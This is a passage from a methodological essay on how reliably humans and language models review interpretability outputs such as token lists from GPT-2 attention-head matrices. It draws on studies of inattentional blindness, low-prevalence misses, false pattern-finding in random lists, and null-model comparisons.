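Biologists have tested how language models respond to a list with no meaning, which most studies of features leave out. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024) gave five models lists of genes and asked them to name each list, analyze it briefly and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the genes seemed unrelated, the model was supposed to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a confidence of 0.

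GPT-4 first named 1,000 gene lists from the Gene Ontology, a database of genes and their known functions. For 60% of the lists, its name was closer in meaning to the official one than to at least 95% of the other names in the database. The success rate was 73% when more general versions of the right answer also counted, such as "Lipid Metabolism and Trafficking" for a specific process involving fats.

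Hu and colleagues then took 100 of the lists and made two altered versions of each, one with half of the genes replaced by random genes and one with all of them replaced. GPT-4 gave medium or high confidence to 98% of the real lists and declined to name 87% of the random lists. Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct lowered their confidence on the altered lists but were still falsely confident about random lists. Llama 2 showed no significant drop in confidence.

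An ordinary enrichment test did about as well as GPT-4 on random lists, finding nothing significant in 85% of them. On the mixed lists, where half of the genes shared a function, the test usually still reported a function and GPT-4 was less confident. Hu and colleagues count this in GPT-4's favour because it was more cautious, but a test that reports the shared function is arguably right.

An error rate of 13% would be far too high for reviewing a matrix. A model that names 13% of random lists would produce about 940,000 names for GPT-2's OV matrices even if every row were meaningless.

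A newer test suggests that 87% was optimistic. *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on 4,146 lists, using a modified prompt that asked for up to five functions per list. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.75 for real lists and 0.69 for completely random ones, and it returned more than 99% of the maximum number of names at every level of randomness. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which caused the change, but a reviewer can't assume that a model will recognise a meaningless list because an earlier one did.

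Tan and colleagues had more success with a separate statistical test. They turned a written summary of each gene, and each proposed function, into vectors, then checked whether the listed genes were closer to the function than other genes were. About 83% of the functions proposed for real lists passed, compared with 43% for half-random lists and 6% for random ones. A similar test for tokens should use vectors from a model other than the one under review, because the tokens in an OV row were selected partly for their position in that model's embeddings.

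In *GeneAgent*, a language model checks its answers against biological databases. It outperformed GPT-4 on 1,106 gene lists, but all of them had a known name, so the comparison doesn't show whether checking stops a model from naming meaningless lists. When Elhelo and Geva's students checked GPT-4o's descriptions of attention heads, they found that it had named some meaningless lists.

### Language models as data analysts

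Given the whole matrix and the ability to run code, a model could do more than give names to lists. It could choose how to summarize the matrix, draw pictures and report anything strange. To do this, it would have to notice things nobody had asked about.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) tested two language models on a dataset made for an experiment on students. The dataset lists the daily steps and body mass index of 1,786 people, and plotting one against the other produces a picture of a gorilla. ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both plotted the data, then reported averages and correlations without mentioning anything odd. When given an image of the plot and asked about it, both described an artificial pattern, but neither identified a gorilla. The test was informal, and both models are now old.

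Models have since become much better at reading plots. In *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, Couch and Altman (2026) secretly altered well-known datasets so that plots of them contradicted what a model expected. The best score on this test rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The earlier models could read plots with neutral labels, so the errors came from their expectations. In one experiment, Couch and Altman made a model begin its answer with the correct reading, and the model then contradicted that reading. Models could make the same kind of error with token lists. For example, a model that expects "France" to promote "Paris" might report that link in a row that lacks it. A reviewer could test for this by altering a few rows.

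Subtle problems are still hard for models to spot. In July 2026, Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, published a test of whether models doing an ordinary analysis notice realistic flaws, such as a stuck sensor or a few points that someone filled in along a line. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. They usually reported more obvious versions of the flaws. Models were less likely to notice a flaw after adding a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being asked. Posit believes that an attentive human analyst would do well on the test but gives no human scores.

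Repeating an analysis with a language model can give a different answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. Each run tested a fixed hypothesis, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. On every dataset, some runs supported the hypothesis and others did not. The share of supportive runs was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the model was told to look for supporting results than when it was told the hypothesis was implausible.

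A language model also audited every run and approved 67% of them. The approved runs still reached different conclusions, depending partly on the prompt. Reviewers who rely on a language model therefore have to publish the exact prompt and all the runs, since they could otherwise repeat the analysis until it gave the answer they wanted.

### Who checks the descriptions?

The best argument for using language models as readers is that they can read everything, then reread it under different conditions. For example, a language model can read millions of rows from a random head, which a person can't do, to learn how often meaningless rows get a convincing name. This takes about as much computation as reading the real matrix.

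But runs of the same model don't count as separate reviewers. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of flaw 84% of the time. If ten runs made independent errors, at least one would find the flaw in over 80% of cases. But if they all miss it for the same reason, the other nine runs add nothing. Using the same model to write and score descriptions creates a similar risk, because it may misread a description in the same way it misread the data. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the auditor and one of the four analysts.

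People can check a model's work, but this also takes time. In a study by Hu and colleagues, four scientists checked 403 sentences that GPT-4 had written about 20 gene lists. They found support for every fact in 354 of them, or 88%. Of the rest, 15 assigned a gene the wrong function and 34 contained speculation that the scientists couldn't confirm. They also checked 489 references that an automated system had added, and 22% did not clearly support the text.

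The scientists spent up to about ten minutes looking for evidence before giving up on a statement. At the pace assumed earlier, a person could study a row's top 30 tokens in less time. Checking individual statements can also miss the main error, because every statement about the individual genes on a random list could be true while the name for the whole list is wrong.

A person who reads only the description may never see the tokens that contradict it. Seeing the description can also influence someone who does look at the data, as may have happened with Elhelo and Geva's students. EleutherAI reports that people and models write similar descriptions, but its human sample was one researcher's descriptions of 35 features. Reviewers would learn more if they read a random sample of rows before seeing the model's descriptions, then compared those descriptions with what they had read. For the other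 rows, they can ask the model for claims that code can test, such as lists of tokens that should and should not score highly.

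## When do reviewers miss structure that is there?

Reviewers who read the rows themselves can still miss structure in them. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure for decades, mostly with pictures and tasks that take seconds. A few experiments are closer to reviewing a matrix because they tested people analysing data or reading text.

### A gorilla in a dataset

In one experiment, people watched a video of students passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. About half of them missed a person in a gorilla suit who stopped in the middle of the game and thumped their chest. Yanai and Lercher tested whether people analyzing data can make a similar mistake in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020).

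The plot of an invented dataset shows a gorilla, which two language models later failed to notice. The dataset came in two files, one for men and one for women. One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group got only one question: "What do you conclude from the dataset?"

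Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses (64%) found the gorilla, compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses to test (26%). The share was about 2.4 times as high in the group without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher describe that group as almost five times more likely to find it, but this is true only of the odds, for which they report a ratio of 4.8.

The study had too few students to show how large the effect is. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with any odds ratio from about 1.1 to 22. The p-value was 0.034, but it would have been 0.08 on the same test if one of the nine students who found the gorilla had missed it. According to a reanalysis in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, the results are about six times as likely if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if they make no difference. Someone who initially thought the effect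 as likely as not should end up about 86% confident in it. If the effect could go in either direction, the factor falls from six to three. Students with hypotheses also seemed more likely to give up early or not start, which could have skewed the comparison, though that difference may be chance.

*The data-hypothesis relationship* (Felin, Koenderink and colleagues, 2021) compares such experiments to a magician's trick, in which the experimenters hide something, distract people and then reveal what they missed. It adds that a gorilla has no bearing on a question about health, and that nobody can explore data without some idea of what to look for. Yanai and Lercher reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that the distraction was deliberate, since they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract people. The gorilla only showed whether a student had plotted the data. The critics' final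 response, *Data bias* (2021), maintains that data become meaningful only through someone's questions.

The gorilla is more relevant than the critics allow, because a plot with that shape shows that someone made up the data. But the reply also narrows what the experiment shows, since students with hypotheses often never drew the plot, which is different from looking at a gorilla and failing to see it. Reviewers of a matrix can easily make the same mistake, because they can compute whether a head links countries to capitals without looking at any other row. Inviting them to report anything else may not make them look, since most of the students with hypotheses had such an invitation and still missed the gorilla.

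### Looking without noticing

People can also miss a shape in a plot they are looking at. In *Jurassic Mark*, Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) showed people 35 scatterplots of blue crosses, blue circles and green circles, and asked them to judge how the crosses were arranged. In two of the plots, the green circles formed a dinosaur. When each plot stayed on the screen for one second, 14 of 15 people missed the dinosaur. At 2.5 seconds, 11 of 18 missed it.

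Other people saw the same plots but were told to watch for anything unusual, and only 5 of 20 missed the dinosaur at the faster speed and 2 of 19 at the slower one. These figures probably understate how many people missed it, because 5 of the 17 who reported a dinosaur at the slower speed also reported a gorilla, which was never there.

Radiologists have more time and much more practice. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 of them to look for small lumps in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla into the last case. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average lump, but 20 of the radiologists missed it, as did all 25 untrained people who took the same test. Eye tracking showed that most of the radiologists who missed it had looked straight at it. Felin and colleagues argue that they would have found it if someone had asked them to look for anything unusual. The dinosaur experiment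 suggests that this is right, but it also means that a reviewer's instructions partly determine what the reviewer can find.

Expertise may make reviewers more likely to miss structure. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts missed a large one more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen see this as a sign of skill, since experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to their task. But when people review a language model, nobody knows in advance which tokens are irrelevant.

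Expectations can also affect what people report from a plot they have been told to study. In *Novel predictions arise from contradictions* (2021), Yanai and Lercher asked 171 computer science students whether an invented dataset suggested that wealth leads to happiness. In the data, wealthier people were less happy overall but happier within each age group. Among students who had expected wealth and happiness to rise together, 35% said yes, compared with 13% of those who had expected the opposite. The question asked about cause, so some students may have seen the trend within each age group and still reasonably answered no. But both sets of students saw the same plot, and their answers differed according to what they had expected.

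### An out-of-place sentence

The experiment most like reading token lists is *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), which gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to describe any abnormalities and suggest next steps. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 46 physicians, it was a normal eye examination finding in the middle of a passage about bones. For the other 44, it was a line from the television show *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead."

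Three quarters of the physicians who got the television quote noticed it, but only 22% of those who got the eye examination did. Experienced physicians did not do significantly better than those still in training. The true rates may be higher, because some physicians could have noticed the inserted text without mentioning it. In a pilot test, the researchers' colleagues easily found the inserted text when asked to look for it.

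The difference between the two sentences matters more for a token list than either rate. An obscenity in a list of French cities is like the television quote, and most readers would probably notice it. The name of a toxic compound in a list of ordinary chemicals is more like the eye examination, because it seems to belong there. So a reviewer who spots every obscenity may still miss the more important entry. The comparison is imperfect because a report has sentences and an argument to follow, whereas a token list may consist of fragments with no expected order.

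### When dangerous entries are rare

The physicians didn't know there was anything to find. People who know what they are looking for still miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated luggage scans. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from about 7% to 30%, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as a four-fold increase.

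In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. Other differences between a clinic and a test session may explain part of the gap.

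People demand much more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, according to a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. The shift in how much evidence people demand may be somewhat smaller than it appears. Small studies reported more extreme results than large ones, which can be a sign that less striking results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

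A hypothetical example shows what such a shift would do. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each row of a GPT-2 matrix is, and that impression can be expressed as a number. The numbers average 0 for harmless rows and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Ten of the 50,257 rows are dangerous.

| Reviewer reports rows above | Dangerous rows missed | Harmless rows reported |
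|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | about 8,000 |
| 2 | 50% | about 1,100 |

The stricter reviewer misses half of the dangerous rows, despite being just as perceptive. This reviewer has good reason to be strict, since almost every report is a false alarm.

People may also stop looking too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which over a third of radiologists' missed cancers were in areas they had never looked at directly. When targets are rare, people seem to give up on each image sooner. A reviewer with a list of 30 tokens might read the first ten and move on. Attention may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

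The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right, but this also increased false alarms. Showing people where they had looked did not help either, and in breast screening, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still calls the effect stubborn.

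Two findings suggest that the tendency to miss rare targets might be weaker when people review a matrix. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more targets when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's answers more when they learned after every answer whether they were right, and a reviewer of a matrix rarely gets that feedback. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, and they start to count more things as targets. Reading rows one by one is arguably closer to that than to searching a picture.

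However, the targets in a matrix may be much rarer than in any of these experiments. In most of the conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, 2 to 5% of displays had targets. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The made-up reviewer's ten dangerous rows are about one row in 5,000. Larger differences in prevalence produced larger shifts in Caruso and colleagues' data, but few experiments tested rates below 1%, so the miss rate at one in 5,000 is a guess.

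### Vague targets, second targets and long sessions

Whether reviewers miss a target also depends on how precisely they can describe it. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain categories. When category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, they missed 23% of category targets and 9% of specific ones. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. "Any token that could help someone make a weapon" is a category, and its members would be rare in most rows. Ten listed tokens are easier for a reviewer to look for, and a computer can find every one.

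Finding one target may lead people to miss the next. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, reports that radiologists who notice one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the same image. Researchers measure this effect by comparing how often people find a target when it appears alone and when they have already found another. The effect doesn't always appear. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* describes two experiments that tested for a drop in accuracy after the first find and detected none, even though one used the standard method. A reviewer of token lists might record an obscenity at the top of a row and skip the other 29 tokens, but whether reviewers do this is unknown.

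Reviewers may also miss more as a session goes on. In an experiment Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and reported when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Reading a random sample of 300 rows takes 42.5 hours, so a decline that begins within an hour would affect nearly all of the reading.

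But a double jump lasts only a moment, so anyone whose attention lapses misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A token list also stays in view, and reviewers can take breaks or reread a row. The decline could be smaller for them, although rereading only helps if they realise their attention lapsed.

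### Flaws that standard charts hide

A reviewer who looks at charts instead of lists depends on how the software draws them. *Looks Good To Me* (Correll, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can see serious flaws in ordinary charts of 50 numbers. Each display had 20 charts. Nineteen showed random samples from a bell-shaped distribution, and one had a gap where values were missing, a clump of outliers, or a spike of identical values. The 30 people in the analysis were told which kind of flaw to look for, and they picked the right chart 49% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They found 59% of the spikes, 49% of the outliers and 39% of the gaps.

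The charts' settings greatly affected what people found. A histogram groups numbers into bins and draws a bar for each. With seven bins, the number that a common default rule gives, people found gaps 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 14 bins, they found them 36% of the time. No setting worked best for every feature. In density plots, which show the data's distribution as a smooth curve, less smoothing made gaps and spikes easier to see, but more smoothing made outliers easier to see.

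The participants were members of the public, and experts who know their data might do better. But the task was easier than an audit in some ways, because participants knew that every display contained a flaw and what kind it was. The flaws were also large, affecting at least 10 of the 50 numbers.

A dangerous row would be much harder to see. Suppose one row of GPT-2's OV matrix raises ten dangerous outputs by 10 standard deviations, and a reviewer draws a histogram of that row with bins half a standard deviation wide. The tallest bar would contain about 9,900 tokens. If that bar were 500 pixels high, the bar for the ten dangerous outputs would be half a pixel high, so the chart would look normal. A single extreme cell disappears in a similar way when software averages many cells into one pixel.

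Reviewers can miss structure even when the right information is on screen. In a study from *Dead or Alive* (2023), 16 experienced data analysts had 30 minutes to clean a table of apartment listings. They knew it contained at least ten errors, and their software automatically drew a chart and summary for every column. The researchers scored them on 16 errors and other noteworthy facts, nearly all visible in the software. On average, the analysts found about seven of the 16. A version of the software that updated itself after every change did not significantly improve the result.

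Some problems were much easier to find than others:

| Problem in the data | Analysts who found it |
|---|---|
| Placeholder text instead of a county | 81% |
| Negative prices | 69% |
| Extreme prices | 44% |
| Duplicate listings | 38% |
| Extreme floor areas | 6% |

The time limit probably explains some of the misses, and the analysts also had to fix the errors and write a report. But only one of the 16 found the extreme floor areas, even though the software displayed them. The table had about 25,000 cells (1,942 rows and 13 columns), while a single GPT-2 token-pair matrix has 100,000 times as many.

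## When do reviewers see structure that is not there?

Someone who looks for a theme in 30 unrelated tokens will sometimes find one. To judge how much evidence a theme provides, a reviewer needs to know how often people find themes in meaningless lists. One study of language-model weights measured this rate.

### Themes in random token lists

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied the vectors that feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia text, and projected each neuron's vector onto the vocabulary. Graduate students in natural language processing then read the top 30 tokens for each of the 280 neurons. For each list, they had to:

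1. Look for patterns that occur in at least four of the tokens.
2. Assign each token to a pattern, or to none.
3. Classify each pattern as semantic, such as animals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For WikiLM there was a third class, names.

A list took 8.5 minutes on average, the pace behind the earlier estimates of reading time.

For comparison, Geva and colleagues included ten random vectors per model, with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

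| Lists | Tokens that fitted a pattern | Patterns per list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, real vectors | 37% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, random vectors | 16% | about 0.5 |
| WikiLM, real vectors | 55.1% | 1.5 |
| WikiLM, random vectors | 22.7% | about 0.5 |

The real vectors scored much higher than the random lists, so the students were finding some structure. But in both models, the random figure was about two-fifths of the real one. Without the random lists, readers could not tell how much of the 37% to discount.

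Some kinds of pattern distinguish real vectors from random ones better than others. In GPT-2, semantic patterns covered 24.9% of the tokens for real vectors and only 4% for random ones. By subtraction, syntactic patterns covered about 12% for both, so they give no evidence that the real vectors differ from noise. In WikiLM's random lists, the students found only names, with no semantic or syntactic patterns. Names make up a large part of WikiLM's vocabulary, so four in a list of 30 is not surprising.

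These comparisons are rough, because ten random lists contain only 300 tokens. The 4% is 12 tokens, or at most three patterns. The protocol description also leaves out whether the students knew which lists were random. If they did, they may have been less willing to see patterns in them.

The counting rules also made a large difference. Geva and colleagues had the students read lists for the combined output of whole feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, 46% of the tokens in these lists fitted a pattern if "stop words and punctuation" counted as a pattern, and 11.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is below the 16% for random vectors, even though a layer's output certainly affects the model. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the results could have reported either number.

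Geva and colleagues think their figures understate how many concepts the vectors contain. The tokens come without context, and many are rare words, parts of words or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", require knowledge that few readers have. The students could search the web, and WikiLM's tokens came with short descriptions from a dictionary or Wikipedia where available. This probably helped them recognize patterns like the villages one, but more facts about each token also give reviewers more ways to connect unrelated tokens.

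### One neuron, several meanings

A reviewer can also find a pattern that is real in the examples they read but wrong as a description of the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave sentences to BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at which sentences most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a set of novels, they described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. A reviewer could have labeled the neuron confidently from any one set, but the label would have differed from set to set.

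To see how often reviewers find patterns that are not there, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top sentences for some direction or a random selection. Two people judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
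| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The neurons look highly meaningful when compared with random sentences, but no more meaningful than random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's internal vectors which dataset a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The same effect makes the top tokens of a random direction look related. Finally, people differed in how many patterns they found. One found 0.56 per direction and another found 1.6, although they hadn't all read the same sets.

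In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences least like the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left such outliers out.

Some neurons do track something general. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than chance would produce. So most of the trends were real but specific to one kind of text.

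*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one specific token may not be subject to the illusion, since they should behave the same way in any context. The paper's examples for each neuron came from at least two of the sources in a large mixed collection of text. It concedes that reviewers could still misread a neuron whose strongest activations occur only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose.

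An OV matrix doesn't depend on sample texts, so its rows can't change meaning from one dataset to the next. But a reviewer who reads only some of the rows can still see a pattern that doesn't hold for the rest. For example, a head that promotes capital cities after every country on a list may do something quite different for the other 50,000 tokens.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

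In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for how many it ran.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations in each layer and split them into principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They then tested whether each component correlated with the reviewer's opinion of the film. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would remove these results.

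A simple classifier, called a probe, learned to predict the opinion from the same random model's activations with better than chance accuracy. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result, because some trace of a word like "excellent" reaches the last layer even in a random network. A reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned to recognise opinions.

The remedy is to compare the trained model with a null model rather than with guessing. The paper lists several, and each suits a different question:

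- Random weights in the same architecture show what any network of that design would produce.
- Random weights in one block show whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- A random rotation of a layer's activations shows whether the result depends on particular neurons or axes.
- Shuffled labels show whether the method can fit labels that mean nothing.
- Partly trained copies show when in training the result appeared.

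If a reviewer analyses B null models in the same way as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised models each. For opinions about films, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. In the third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, the null models kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and adding randomised layers lowered this to 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the randomised ones,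 so the finding was real, and the comparison showed how much of it came from the embeddings.

A reviewer can build a null model for an attention head with little compute by inserting a random 64 × 64 rotation between the value and output weights and recomputing the OV matrix. The rotation preserves the matrix's low rank, the trained embeddings, and the subspaces the head reads from and writes to. It scrambles only the connection between what the head reads and what it writes, which is the connection that a claim such as "this head links countries to capitals" describes.

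The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a reviewer gives one theme to a head that does ten things.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- In a mismatch between measurement and claim, the researcher measures one thing and asserts another, such as measuring that a probe can read opinions from a network and asserting that the network computes them.

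Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches. The paper regards non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same evidence, as the deeper problem. For example, two heads might both link "France" to "Paris", with either one enough to produce the right answer. "Head A supplies the capital" and "head B supplies the capital" will then each pass a test that keeps the named head and switches off the other. Testing more countries won't distinguish the two explanations, and neither will a preference for simplicity, since they are equally simple. The reviewer needs a different test, such as changing one head at a time and measuring its own effect on the logits. If no such test separates the explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

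The paper is a position statement, and its own experiments cover only probes. For other methods, it relies on earlier work, including Heap and colleagues' finding that automated descriptions of features score about as well in large random models as in trained ones. In the largest model, this held whether they kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings, randomised these too, or used the weights from before training.

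Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that features from trained models are meaningless. In later layers, those features responded to a wider range of tokens, while features from random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has structure, in that only a few concepts are present at a time, and that a random network preserves or even sharpens this structure. Small simulations gave some support to both ideas but did not settle which matters more.

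Reading a random network's feature more carefully won't show that the feature didn't come from training. But if a reader imagines a theme in a list of unrelated tokens, a second reader or a fresh sample might expose the error.

### False findings in charts

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) invented data so that they could check people's conclusions against its true structure, and found that over 60% of the conclusions were false.

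The more charts an analyst looks at, the more likely it is that at least one will show a pattern by chance, just as running more statistical tests makes a false positive more likely. Similarly, someone who rolls a pair of dice 100 times has a 94% chance of getting two sixes at least once.

*Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) describes the method in detail. The 28 participants were students with some training in statistics and experience of data analysis. Each received a different dataset about shoppers or sleepers, with 300 or 1,000 records, and had up to 15 minutes to explore it with charts and write down "any reliable observations". The researchers had linked random pairs of attributes and left everything else unrelated, so they could immediately mark a claimed relationship as right or wrong. To check more complicated claims, such as the average age of married people, they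 generated 100 million records from the same model.

Each participant's accuracy was the share of their observations that were correct. Denying a real relationship so also counted as an error, but most errors were reports of patterns that didn't exist, according to lecture slides on the study by Garg and Wang (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*.

The 60% share of false findings depends as much on the data as on the students. A dataset with 12 attributes has 66 possible pairs, and only six were related, so someone who claimed relationships at random would have been wrong 91% of the time. The students probably did better than chance, although many of their observations were about averages or the shapes of distributions rather than pairs. If real patterns are even rarer in a token-pair matrix, equally skilled reviewers would have a higher share of false findings.

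Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Odds and Insights*, that nobody had told the students how mistakes would be penalized, so they may have tried to report as much as possible. In the researchers' own experiment, 180 people saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of a region's 200 shops, and people had to decide whether the whole region was profitable. About 70% of the regions were not. People earned 50 points for correctly calling a region profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so. They lost 40 points for missing a profitable region and earned 10 for correctly rejecting an unprofitable one. With these payoffs, calling a region profitable is worthwhile only if one is at least 64% sure.

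Three groups of 60 people each saw a different form of chart. One group saw only a dot for each shop, another saw the average with a bar for its uncertainty, and the third saw a curve showing how likely each possible average was. People who saw bars were wrong about 39% of the regions they called profitable, and people who saw curves were wrong about 34%. A simple rule that tests every chart separately would have been wrong about 43 to 46% of the regions it called profitable, and people who saw only dots did worse than that. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would have kept the share between 5 and 17%.

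Showing uncertainty therefore helped, but people still fell far short of a formal correction and missed more of the profitable regions. The effect of the payments is unknown because everyone received the same ones. The drop from 60% to below 40% can't be attributed to them either, because the tasks differed and real effects were more common in the later study. People also learned their score after each round, which reviewers of a matrix do not, and some became more cautious when they lost points.

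Participants mostly did not adjust for the number of charts they judged. Their false positive rate was about the same for 12 charts as for 20, although a proper correction becomes stricter as the number of tests grows. Of the 180 participants, 37 described changing their strategy, but only two did so in advance because of the number of charts.

### Comparisons that nobody wrote down

Sarma and colleagues knew how many charts each person had judged, but when people explore freely, that number is unknown. Zgraggen and colleagues reconstructed it by tracking the students' eyes, then watching the recordings with them and asking what they had been looking for at each step. According to Garg and Wang, the students reported an average of 5.5 observations each and made another 22 comparisons that they didn't report, probably because nothing looked interesting.

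When the researchers tested the students' observations on the data that had suggested them, 11% of those that passed were false, about twice the intended 5%. Testing them on new data reduced this to 4.6%. Testing them on the original data worked nearly as well, at 6%, when the researchers corrected for the unreported comparisons as well as the reported ones. Identifying the unreported comparisons required an eye tracker and a second viewing.

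Reading token lists involves the same kind of hidden search. A student in the study by Geva and colleagues compared each list with every category that came to mind and wrote down only those that fitted. If a category covers 2% of the vocabulary and tokens are drawn independently, about 0.3% of random 30-token lists will contain four or more of its members. A reader who can recognise 100 such categories will find at least one in about a quarter of random lists. Broader categories appear far more often. A third of GPT-2's tokens start with a capital letter, so 99.7% of random lists would contain at least four of them. Related tokens also have similar vectors, which raises the rates for narrower categories further.

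The same thing happens with every other choice. A researcher may look at several layers, datasets or cut-offs, or at dozens of neurons, and publish the one that made sense. Each choice can be reasonable, and the researcher may not think of the discarded ones as tests. Failing to compare a result with one from a random, untrained network can matter more than failing to record other comparisons, because correcting for the number of tests would not reveal that the untrained network gives the same result.

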